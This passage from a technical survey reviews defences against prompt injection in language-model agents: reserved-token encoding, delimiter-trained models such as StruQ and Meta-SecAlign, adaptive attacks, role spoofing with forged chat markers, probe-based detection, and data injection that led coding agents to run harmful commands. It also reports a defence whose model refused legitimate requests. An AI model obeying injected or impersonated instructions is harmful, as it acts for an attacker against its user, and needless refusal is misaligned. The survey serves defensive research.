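where + means placing one list after another. The template's own markers become reserved tokens, and a marker spelled out on the page becomes ordinary ones. The page keeps every character, so the model can still answer questions about it. The method needs no training.

For a few tokenizers, removing the search isn't enough because the basic vocabulary itself contains markers. Kimi-K2's, for example, includes five tool markers. For these tokenizers, the encoder compares every way to divide the text into tokens, excludes those that use the markers, and picks the remaining one with the fewest tokens. At least one always remains because the vocabulary has a token for each possible byte.

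The protection lasts only as long as the program keeps the token numbers. If it converts them back to text and tokenizes the whole prompt again, the result is

E(p + u + s)

which is the ordinary encoding, in which the marker on the page is a reserved token. This could happen in a system where one program encodes the prompt safely but sends it as text to another program that runs the model. The text is the same before and after, so comparing the strings wouldn't reveal the problem. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the defence belongs where the program calls the tokenizer, since nothing in the string can preserve it.

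Encoding the parts of a prompt separately can also alter the text where they meet. According to Mistral, some of its older tokenizers add a space every time a program calls them, so dividing a prompt into three parts can introduce spaces that the model's template doesn't have. Zhan and colleagues compared separate and joint encoding on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, using injections whose markers kept their normal encoding, and found a difference of at most one token.

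The encoder seems not to affect ordinary traffic. It changed no tokens in 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, none of which contained an injection. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with it (69.0%) as without it (64.9%). That comparison used only 57 tasks and could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so the unchanged tokens are better evidence.

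Yang and colleagues propose a similar encoder that doesn't require developers to label untrusted text. It first fills the chat template with placeholders, so any reserved markers in the result must have come from the template. It converts those markers directly to numbers and encodes everything else, including the system prompt and the user's request, with a tokenizer that can't produce them. On prompts without attacks, the output was identical to that of standard tokenization. Developers can therefore no longer create a reserved token by typing its spelling into a message, which some existing programs may rely on.

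Neither encoder stops injections that don't need reserved tokens. When Zhan and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against their own encoder, the attacks regained much of the success that the defence had removed.

### Where these results apply

The findings concern open-weight models on a developer's own servers, where the developer controls the tokenizer. Online model services usually accept only text, and customers can't choose how the tokenizer encodes a web page or see the resulting token IDs. Researchers have tested imitation markers against these closed models too, but they can't hold the text constant and change only the tokens.

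The encoder that Zhan and colleagues recommend also requires the untrusted parts of the prompt to be identified. This is simple when a tool result arrives as a separate message, but harder when a developer has already pasted a retrieved passage into the user's request, because the program then has one string and no record of where the passage begins. The same problem arises when an assistant quotes a web page in one reply and the program includes that reply in the next prompt as the assistant's own words.

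Much of the detailed evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are small and well behind the best models of late 2026. The newer models that Yang and colleagues tested don't show a clear trend. Gemma-4-31B resisted nearly all injections once the system prompt contained a warning, while Qwen3.8-27B often followed injected instructions even without markers. The effect of reserved tokens varies so much between models that developers have to measure it on the model they use, by sending the same text with the markers encoded as reserved tokens and as plain text.

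Such a measurement requires logging the token numbers as well as the text. NVIDIA makes this point about a different problem, in which someone with access to a tokenizer's files edits them so that "deny" reaches the model as "allow". A log of the text alone would still show "deny".

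## Models trained to obey reserved delimiters

Ordinary chat models learn to associate reserved tokens with authority as a by-product of training, but several research groups have trained models to do this deliberately. Such a model should follow instructions only when they appear after one delimiter, and treat the text after another as data. Unlike spotlighting, this method needs no description in the system prompt, because the model learned the rule in training. But the delimiters that reach the model must match the ones it was trained on.

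### StruQ's front end and filter

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed that programs give a model the instruction and the data as two separate inputs, as they already do with databases. A program called the front end then joins the two into one prompt. The prompt's format comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, which introduces each part with three hash marks, a word ("instruction", "input" or "response") and a colon. The front end replaces these with five reserved tokens, one for the hash marks, one for the colon and one for each of the three words.

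Before joining the parts, the front end deletes any text in the data that spells one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until it finds nothing left to delete, as AWS's filter for tag characters does.

It also deletes every pair of adjacent hash marks, because the researchers found that forged delimiters made with ordinary hash marks were somewhat effective. One possible reason is that each new token started with the vector of the text it replaced, and training then moved the two apart. The researchers initialized the tokens this way because the model could not learn a good vector from scratch during fine-tuning.

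### What the filter destroys

Deleting pairs of hash marks damages ordinary documents. In Markdown, a common format for technical text, the number of hash marks shows the level of a heading. Removing two marks turns a second-level heading into plain text and a third-level heading into a top-level one. The C programming language uses two hash marks as an operator, so the filter would also break some code.

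No later program can undo this. If f is the filter, then

f(`## Results`) = f(`#### Results`) = ` Results`

and nothing in the output shows which heading the page contained. The filter also leaves gaps in any page that discusses StruQ's delimiters, which is the kind of damage that Yang and colleagues measured.

An encoder that never turns untrusted text into reserved tokens would make the first part of the filter unnecessary. The rule about hash marks would still be needed, because forgeries that used them worked as ordinary text.

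### Training the model to ignore misplaced instructions

StruQ's training data comes from a public set of examples, each with an instruction p, some data d and a good answer r. The researchers leave half of the examples unchanged so that the model stays useful. In a quarter, they take the instruction p′ and data d′ of another example and add them to the end of the data:

(p, d + p′ + d′) → r

The right answer is still r, so the model learns to ignore p′. In the last quarter, a fake delimiter and a made-up answer come before the second instruction, so the data seems to contain a finished exchange followed by a new request. The fake delimiters come from a large collection that excludes the real ones. Examples without data stay unchanged.

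The injected instructions come from the same set as the genuine ones, so the model can't recognize them by topic or style. Chen and colleagues suspect this is one reason StruQ did better than the training method in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. That method also used special delimiter tokens, but it had no filter, gave the tokens random starting vectors and didn't train on clean examples. In Chen and colleagues' test, that method lowered the model's utility score from 53.9% to 26.0%.

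StruQ was tested on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023, using 208 tasks with an injected instruction to print a fixed word. Forging the real delimiters worked 96% of the time on both models without a defence and never with StruQ. StruQ was much weaker against injections found by automated search, and the strongest search method still succeeded in more than half of the cases.

### Textual against reserved delimiters

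The researchers then trained versions of Llama-7B with delimiters that combined ordinary text and reserved tokens in different ways. Utility is the share of 805 answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model. The last column gives the success rate of the best attack that used the real delimiters or close imitations.

| Hash marks | Words | Colon | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
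| Text | Text | Text | 66.0% | 1% |
| Text | Reserved | Text | 62.6% | 1% |
| Reserved | Text | Text | 60.2% | 1% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Text | 64.0% | 1% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | 67.6% | 1% |

The filter was on in every row, and reserved tokens added no measurable security beyond it. One percent of 208 cases is about two successful attacks, too few for the test to show an improvement. The 1.6-point advantage in utility over plain text is also small, given a standard error of 0.7 points for each score. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' description of the fully reserved version as more secure in practice. Mixing the two kinds of delimiter clearly made the model worse.

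The ablation is mainly of historical interest now, but it suggests that the filter and the training provided most of the protection. The paper states that forging the real delimiters would succeed without the filter, but it gives no success rate.

### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer too

StruQ trains the model only on the right answer. With V possible tokens at each of L positions, there are Vᴸ possible answers, so raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of any particular other. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model on both a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the function but ends with a question about dinosaurs. The preferred answer, y⁺, is the function, and the rejected answer, y⁻, is a reply about dinosaurs.

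The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where x is the prompt with the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

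On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answer was about −140 after StruQ training and −300 after SecAlign training. The strongest attack in the paper's tests succeeded against StruQ 27% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 1% and 8% against SecAlign.

For these two models, Chen and colleagues used the delimiters the models already had. On Llama3, the instruction went in the system message and the data in the user message. On Mistral, the delimiter between instruction and data was a single space, which can't mark where the data begins because the instruction also contains spaces. Yet SecAlign did better on Mistral than on Llama3, so Mistral must have relied on something else.

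### Meta-SecAlign and the position shortcut

SecAlign always put the training injections at the end of the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, found that Llama-3.3-70B trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last instead of learning to obey the delimiters. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request, which follows a system prompt with its own instructions, so the model sometimes returned an empty reply.

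Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% imitate a finished exchange and have to come last. On AgentDojo, this change in placement alone raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The other change is the source of the answers used in training. SecAlign took them from an old dataset written by text-davinci-003, while Meta-SecAlign uses answers the model itself generated before the training. The preferred answer is the model's reply to the clean prompt, and the rejected one is its reply to the injected instruction alone. Training on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, left attack success on InjecAgent at 28.5%, compared with 0.5% for the model's own answers.

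Meta-SecAlign also gives untrusted text a separate message role, called "input", after the user's message. In the researchers' tests, the 70B model cut attack success on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%. These tests repeated the user's request after each tool result, an extra defence that helps both security and task completion.

Unlike StruQ's filter, this training doesn't damage text that contains instructions. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, Meta-SecAlign succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

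### Independent results for Meta-SecAlign

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed outside test, comparing the released 70B model with Llama-3.3-70B, which it came from. The utility column gives tasks completed without an attack, except for LLMail, which has only figures under attack.

| Benchmark | Attack success, original | Attack success, Meta-SecAlign | Utility, original | Utility, Meta-SecAlign |
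|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 2.1% | 53.7% | 67.0% |
| AgentDyn | 18.5% | 5.4% | 33.7% | 41.7% |
| WASP (web navigation) | 7.6% | 2.4% | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| LLMail (email) | 2.1% | 12.7% | 80.2% | 84.6% |

For fixed attacks, three of the four results confirm the original claims. On LLMail, the defence made things worse. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, but the model called a tool in about 30% of its replies, sometimes using details an attacker had put in an email.

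Shilov and colleagues found larger problems in ordinary use. When a mathematics question followed one worked example, the original model's accuracy was 93.7% and Meta-SecAlign's was 2.0%. Meta-SecAlign often answered the example instead of the question. In conversations with three unrelated requests, it completed only 43% of second requests that came with untrusted data. It sometimes continued an earlier task or treated a new request as data. The researchers are promoting a rival defence, which gives them an interest in reporting such failures, but the failures are large, and the transcripts show the same errors in identifying the current instruction.

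Papers from November 2026 give further reasons for caution. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the 70B model had an attack success rate of 17.5% on newly generated cases, the same as the undefended system. However, the undefended system used a more recent model, and all the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases. *MetaPI* (2026) reports that several defences with near-zero attack success on AgentDojo, including Meta-SecAlign, fell short on a benchmark with more varied tasks.

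*DefenseComposer* (2026) measured an attack success rate of zero for both the smaller 8B version and the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, but each model completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. The paper excludes the result from its main comparison because a model that can't call tools can't call the attacker's tools either.

### Four trained delimiters on a frozen model

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, leave the model's weights unchanged and train only the delimiters. Their method, Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters, adds four to the vocabulary, which mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. If I is the instruction and D the data, the model receives

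[t₁; I; t₂; t₃; D; t₄]

where each t is a delimiter with its own trained vector. A vector in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, so the whole defence consists of 16,384 numbers.

The training target is the answer the frozen model gives to the clean prompt. Half of the roughly 51,000 examples have no injection. For attacked examples, a second term in the loss raises the probability of the target answer relative to the answer the undefended model gave under attack. The table shows attack success rates before and after adding the delimiters.

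| Model | AlpacaFarm | SEP | TaskTracker | CyberSecEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 55.3% → 0% | 74.5% → 2.0% | 16.4% → 0.13% | 45.5% → 7.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 74.5% → 0% | 75.0% → 2.0% | 26.6% → 0.19% | 38.2% → 7.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 89.9% → 0% | 78.5% → 1.6% | 27.7% → 0.11% | 34.6% → 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.8% → 0% | 86.6% → 1.9% | 37.2% → 0.14% | 50.9% → 12.7% |

The rates on CyberSecEval2 are multiples of 1/55, so 7.3% probably means four successes in 55 cases. On AlpacaFarm, the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed except for Qwen2.5, where it rose from 37.7% to 41.7%. StruQ with full retraining had similar attack success rates but gave worse answers. All four models are small and old, and none of the tests involves an agent using tools over several steps.

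The position of the delimiters matters. When the researchers trained four tokens placed together at the start of the prompt, attacks on Llama3.1-8B succeeded 23.1% of the time on AlpacaFarm. Placing tokens at the boundaries instead reduced this to 0.5%. Both setups used a simplified loss.

The model looks up the delimiters' trained vectors after all text processing is finished. If a program inserts the four token numbers directly into the tokenized prompt, a text cleaner can't remove them. If the program instead writes the delimiters as text and lets the tokenizer convert them, a cleaner can remove them and an attacker can forge them, as with any other reserved token. The paper's description fits either method, so a developer has to deliberately choose to insert the token numbers directly.

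Zhao and colleagues present the method as an alternative to retraining, which customers of closed models can't do. But training the vectors also requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send text can't use the method either.

### Labelling every token

Some designs label every token with its source, rather than marking only the edges of a passage. Instructional segment embeddings do this by adding a learned vector for the token's role, such as instruction or data, to the token's embedding.

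ASIDE, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotates the vector of every data token by a fixed amount. It divides the vector's entries into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The word "delete" in a web page therefore has a different vector from "delete" in an instruction, although both have the same token ID. The rotation adds no parameters, and ordinary instruction training then teaches the model to use the difference.

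Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE and segment embeddings with models that had special tokens marking the edges of the instructions and the data, along with a written explanation of those tokens. Their separation score is high if a model follows an extra instruction when it appears in the instructions but not when it appears in the data. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, while segment embeddings brought no consistent gain. On one set of injections, ASIDE reduced average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9%, although the training data contained no injections.

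ASIDE has not worked well in agents. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, the model lost most of its ability to call tools and completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks. Their own defence also labels every token but uses the labels to adjust attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It adds only 46,080 trained parameters to Llama-3.3-70B, and the model can still use tools.

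### When the delimiter doesn't arrive as trained

Each method depends on a guarantee from the software around the model. The table lists each guarantee and the likely result if a genuine delimiter arrives as ordinary text or, in the last row, if a label is missing.

| Method | What the pipeline must guarantee | Likely result of failure | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | The filter runs after all other text processing, and the tokenizer keeps the front end's delimiters as reserved tokens | The model may not recognize the genuine instruction | Only with an attacker's imitations |
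| SecAlign | The prompt has exactly the format used in training | Unpredictable loss of performance, according to its developers | No |
| Meta-SecAlign | Each message has the right role, and text can't escape from its role | Normal answers with unknown protection | Only without injections |
| Trust-boundary delimiters | All four trained vectors arrive in the right places | Close to the undefended model | Only with an attacker's imitations |
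| Segment embeddings, ASIDE | A correct role label stays with every token | The model treats data as instructions | Not directly |

StruQ tested forged delimiters that were misspelled, recapitalized or otherwise altered, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that forged delimiters succeeded at most 0.5% of the time against their four trained models, but they had trained those models on the same five patterns they tested. None of these tests damaged the developer's own delimiters.

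StruQ's textual versions don't show how a model trained on one kind of delimiter would handle another, because each model received the kind it was trained on. If a model trained on reserved tokens received ordinary text instead, the genuine instruction would resemble the imitations it had learned to ignore. The model might then answer badly, which a developer would at least notice.

Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to report wrong delimiters. They replaced the real delimiters in some training examples with fakes and taught the model to reply with a rejection such as "Invalid Delimiters". The model then refused some legitimate requests, and the best attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% for a model with no defensive training. They left this method out of the final system.

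Two evaluations of Meta-SecAlign happen to suggest how it performs without its role markers. Chen and colleagues report that it scored 67.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with five worked examples before each question. Shilov and colleagues measured 16.1% on the same test. Chen's team did not use the model's chat template. That probably explains much of the difference, although the two teams' scores for the original model also differed (67.7% and 56.3%). If it does, removing the role markers improved the model's ordinary answers, and a developer whose system lost them would have no reason to suspect a problem.

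If the input loses all four trust-boundary delimiters, the model is the same as the original, because its weights are frozen and the trained vectors are no longer used. The original model's attack success rates on AlpacaFarm are 55% to 94%. Delimiters that arrive as ordinary words might still help a little, as other textual delimiters do.

Labels on tokens aren't part of the text, so a text cleaner can't delete them. But as with separate encoding, a program loses them if it pastes a web page into the user's message or passes the prompt on as text. Models get a higher separation score in ASIDE if they follow instructions labelled as instructions, so a high-scoring model would probably also follow commands in a web page mislabelled as instructions.

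For the attention-based defence, the effect follows from the mathematics. It adds an amount to each attention score s according to the token's label. If every token has the same label, the amount c is the same everywhere and cancels out:

e^(sᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ + c) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The model then behaves approximately as it did before the defence. The match is not exact because the template's own tokens have a separate label. When Shilov and colleagues labelled whole prompts as trusted, scores on ordinary questions stayed close to the original model's.

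Zhan and colleagues measure the identity gap by comparing the same text encoded as reserved tokens and as ordinary tokens. They point out that this comparison would work unchanged on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, but they didn't run it on these models. To test for lost markers, a researcher would also have to change how the developer's own delimiters are encoded, since the original comparison changes only the forged ones.

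## How well markers protect when they arrive intact

Losing a marker removes only as much protection as the marker provided. The 2024 figures for spotlighting come from tests against one kind of simple attack, and later tests with stronger attacks found far less protection. Models also infer who wrote a passage partly from its style and layout, so an attacker's text can sometimes pass for the user's even when every genuine marker is intact.

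### Attacks designed against the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. They object that most developers test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general search program that ignores how the defence works. The developers of most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

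The team tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, along with prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The team then used a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidate injections on the defended agent, keeps the more successful ones and has a language model rewrite them for the next round. The resulting attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

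People also defeated both defences in an online competition with over 500 participants, producing 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show how often people succeeded or which defence was harder to beat.

One injection that beat prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step that had to come before the user's request. This suggests why an intact boundary may not help. A model could recognize the text as part of a tool result and still comply, because the step seemed to serve the user. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with prompt-based defences and those that worked without them.

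The 95% figure applies to a determined attacker. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. Someone who can send only one email and never sees the assistant's reply has a harder task, although they might practise on the same assistant through their own account.

The figure also applies to delimiters. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking trusted text with special delimiters, whereas Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text. Under either description, the test didn't cover datamarking or encoding. Nasr and colleagues also attacked StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, two of the defences that train a model to recognize delimiters, and concluded that none of the 12 defences they tested was robust.

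### Delimiting on newer models

Delimiters gave mixed results in 2026, even against fixed attacks. Three papers tested the delimiting variant of spotlighting on AgentDojo as a baseline for their own defences. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) proposes planting fake tools and credentials that only a hijacked agent would use. *RAISED* proposes a training method, and *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) proposes checking where each email or payment is going. The table gives attack success rates. The *SPILLWAY* figures are unweighted averages over four groups of tasks.

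| Tested by | Model | No defence | Delimiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rassul and Rashid | GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Rassul and Rashid | GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rassul and Rashid | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Rassul and Rashid | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| *RAISED* | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 43.9% |
| *RAISED* | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| *RAISED* | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 0.9% |
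| Lim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 36% |
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30% | 28% |
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 22% | 21% |

Delimiters seem to make GPT-4o-mini less safe in one study and slightly safer in another, but the two studies used different attacks. Rassul and Rashid wrote 128 of their own, in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish, while Lim and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack.

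The increase that Rassul and Rashid report, from about 51 to about 68 successes in 512 runs, is weak evidence of harm because it could plausibly be chance. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. In the main evaluation, which also had 512 runs per model, 129 attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini and 125 on GPT-5-mini, but the spotlighting comparison implies about 51 and 0, respectively. They may have counted success differently in the two places. Their broader conclusion, that developers can't rely on delimiters alone, doesn't depend on this increase.

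In *RAISED*, delimiters clearly helped only Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most of these attacks. On AgentDojo, Qwen's average attack success rate was 0.9% with either delimiters or the paper's own training method. Delimiters also helped Qwen but not Gemma on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose documents also contain legitimate instructions that the agent should follow. There, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.5% on Qwen but rose from 53.4% to 54.6% on Gemma. On AgentDojo, Gemma also completed fewer of the user's tasks under attack with delimiters (55.8%) than without them (64.0%). This may be because a delimiter helps only if the model obeys the system prompt's rule about it, but three models are too few to establish this.

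These attacks were all fixed. *RAISED* also tested PISmith, which trains a language model to write injections against a particular target. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of security, because a search can also fail due to its own method.

Lim and colleagues report results for 12 combinations of model and task group. Delimiters lowered the attack success rate in six, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one. They also replayed injections that PISmith had already generated, without adapting them to each defence. On GPT-4o-mini, these injections succeeded 56.8% of the time with no defence and 48.9% with delimiters.

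Delimiters did much better against injections that forged a chat template's role markers. On Qwen3-8B, they cut the attack success rate from 24.5% to 1.3% in office tasks and from 64.8% to 18.1% in Slack tasks. The delimiters may have helped the model identify the forged message as part of a tool result. But the attacks still disrupted the agent, which completed only 19.1% of the user's office tasks and 7.6% of the Slack tasks with delimiters in place.

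### Impersonating the user

Most models learn that the user's requests take priority over anything in a tool result, which gives an attacker a reason to make injected text look as if it came from the user. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) call this role spoofing in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They tested it on current commercial models, using text that read like a user's request, surrounded by imitation role markers.

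Some AgentDojo tasks are so blatantly harmful that a model might refuse them even if the user asked. The researchers therefore gave each model the same tasks both as a user request (the control) and as an injection in a tool result. The ratio of the two success rates estimates how far the model treats injected instructions like the user's. The results are for AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Model | User's request | Injection | Ratio |
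|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

A ratio near 100% means that, on average, the model carried out a task about as often for an attacker as for its user. Claude Opus 5 followed fewer injections than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also refused far more of these tasks when the user asked. Its low rate therefore seems to come from caution about the tasks rather than from distinguishing the attacker from the user. The ratio above 100% reflects a difference of only 1.1 percentage points, which may be noise.

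Edelman and colleagues favoured the attacker by letting the injected text contain any characters and putting it into the tool result without escaping or filtering. Many real tools would change some of those characters, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their test more permissive than usual. They chose this setup to test the models rather than the formatting of particular tools.

A second test removed the effect of harmful requests. The researchers built simple tasks with bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool. The only reason for a model to object to the attacker's task was that the user hadn't asked for it. The injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

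### Which cues the models use

In principle, a model could identify the sender of any passage by finding the latest reserved token that opens a message and reading the role written after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer neural network could do this. But in ordinary training conversations, the reserved tokens, layout and writing style nearly always indicate the same sender. A model can therefore do well by relying on any of them, and nothing forces it to learn to use the reserved tokens, the only one of the three that an attacker can't fake.

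To find out which cues models use, the researchers gave each model a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. In one version, they combined several real messages into one, so that the style of a passage suggested the wrong sender. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the sender, and added imitation role markers. They tried several styles of marker on each model and reported the most effective one.

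Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style than with imitation markers. These results qualify the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify speakers largely from style. Some models rely more on layout, and an attack that imitates both style and layout can work on either kind of model.

Training a model to resist one kind of imitation may make it more vulnerable to another. Edelman and colleagues showed this with a tiny two-layer model trained on artificial conversations. After the model learned the chat format, misleading content fooled it, but imitation markers alone didn't. Further training taught it to resist misleading content, but imitation markers then fooled it, and attacks that combined the two still worked. The model's attention had shifted from the words of nearby messages to the role labels,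 but it didn't distinguish real boundary tokens from copies.

The researchers also fine-tuned a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, which misleading content and imitation markers had both fooled completely. Training on misleading content made it resist new misleading content, and training on imitation markers made it resist new marker styles, but neither gave much protection against the other kind. After training on misleading content, accuracy rose to at most 36.2% on a few styles of imitation marker and didn't improve at all on copies of Qwen's own markers.

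This could explain how a model can do well on benchmarks of ordinary injections and still accept an impostor. Edelman and colleagues think future models might resist the attacks in their paper after training on examples of them, but doubt that this training would teach a model the simple rule.

### Why forged markers work without reserved tokens

Zhan and colleagues found that forged role markers are usually much less effective when they reach an open model as ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues found that imitations still work on commercial models, in which, they say, outside text can't produce the reserved tokens. These results are compatible because Zhan and colleagues compared two encodings of the same forgery, while Edelman and colleagues measured how often a forgery in ordinary tokens succeeds.

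An attack can become much weaker and still work often. The earlier team's results already included many successes with ordinary tokens, although Edelman and colleagues' claim that the attack works on modern models "when implemented correctly" suggests that the team implemented it badly.

A reserved token is one of several cues a model can use to tell instructions from data. Encoding untrusted text separately prevents it from producing reserved tokens, but its wording and any characters that look like markers remain. These can be enough for some models to treat the text as instructions.

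Likewise, a developer's delimiter that arrives intact adds evidence about where a passage came from, but the model may weigh it against contrary evidence in the passage itself. This may partly explain why delimiters affect some models so differently from others.

### Detecting a mistaken role

The software that runs a model normally has a record of which message each token belongs to, even if the model gets it wrong. Edelman and colleagues use this record to detect role spoofing, by comparing each token's true role with the role the model seems to assign it.

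The researchers first tried asking the model who had written each part of a tool result. It wrongly attributed a passage exactly when that passage was an injection that had fooled it. But the questions require extra computation, and an attacker who expects them can tell the model how to answer. When the injections included such an instruction, Gemma 4 31B's answers revealed the misattribution in almost no cases, and Qwen3.5-27B's did so in only 25%.

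They recommend a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model at each token to estimate whether the model is treating that token as part of a tool result. If the probe's output indicates that the model is treating a passage in a tool result as a user message, the software raises an alarm. The probe adds very little computation and doesn't require asking the model about the passage.

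The researchers trained the probe without injections, on artificial conversations made of random tokens, so it couldn't learn to recognize a role by its typical vocabulary. In tests on new kinds of task and injection, it almost perfectly separated clean conversations from attacks, including those the question-asking method had missed. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detected more attacks than probes trained directly on examples of injections. The researchers counted only injections that had worked at least once in eight runs, so the tests measured detection of attacks that could do harm.

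The probe can detect only role spoofing. It would probably miss the injection that presented the attacker's task as a required step, because a model can follow such text even when it correctly classifies the text as tool output. The probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial services don't have, so the providers would have to run it.

It also depends on the software recording the correct role for every token. If a developer pastes a web page into the user's message, an injection in the page that sounds like the user will match its recorded role, so it won't be flagged.

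### Forged data inside a marked document

Spotlighting includes an instruction not to obey anything in a document, but an attacker can also mislead the model about facts. Suppose an assistant receives an email as structured data, with a sender field that the mail service fills in and a body field that anyone can write. If text in the body imitates the start of another email, the assistant may treat it as a real message from someone the user trusts.

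Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's addition to U. If M is the model's behavior, the two kinds of injection look like this:

Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In an instruction injection, the model behaves as if the attacker's words were part of its instructions. In a data injection, it keeps working on the user's task but treats the attacker's words as trusted data. Separating instructions from data doesn't prevent data injection, because the model is confusing untrusted data with trusted data.

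Attackers don't need to reproduce the delimiters exactly. When a program puts an email body into JSON, it usually adds a backslash before each quotation mark so that a parser reads the mark as part of the text. But a model may still treat the mark as the end of the field. On six models, attacks with such inexact delimiters succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of JSON cases and 33.3% to 100% of cases that used the web DOM, a text version of the tree of elements on a page.

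Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in real products. Forged page elements made web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on whatever the attacker chose. A GitHub comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer led coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to run harmful commands. A forged tool response caused an agent to merge a code change without reviewing it. The attacker has to know the agent's data format, a requirement the researchers consider realistic. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

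In this study, instruction injections succeeded against leading agent defences at most 0.7% of the time, but data injections succeeded up to 50%. Lim and colleagues, discussing the study, name the strict policy of CaMeL as an exception. CaMeL plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

If a model accepts near misses, an attacker can succeed without guessing the exact delimiter, so randomizing delimiters no longer limits how often attacks succeed. A random delimiter around a whole tool result also wouldn't separate the sender from the body, since both are inside it. The developer would have to mark each field that outsiders can write, and each marker would have to survive the rest of the pipeline.

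A system could also delete the characters that form delimiters, but removing quotation marks, colons and braces from every email would damage web addresses, times of day and program code, much as StruQ's filter damages Markdown headings. A filter that deleted only exact delimiters would leave inexact ones that the model might still accept.

### Revoking tools instead of marking text

A program outside the model can limit the damage even if the model misidentifies who wrote a passage. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that every reversible marking fails with some possible model, and that a certain restriction on tools works without any marking. The proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each logical step.

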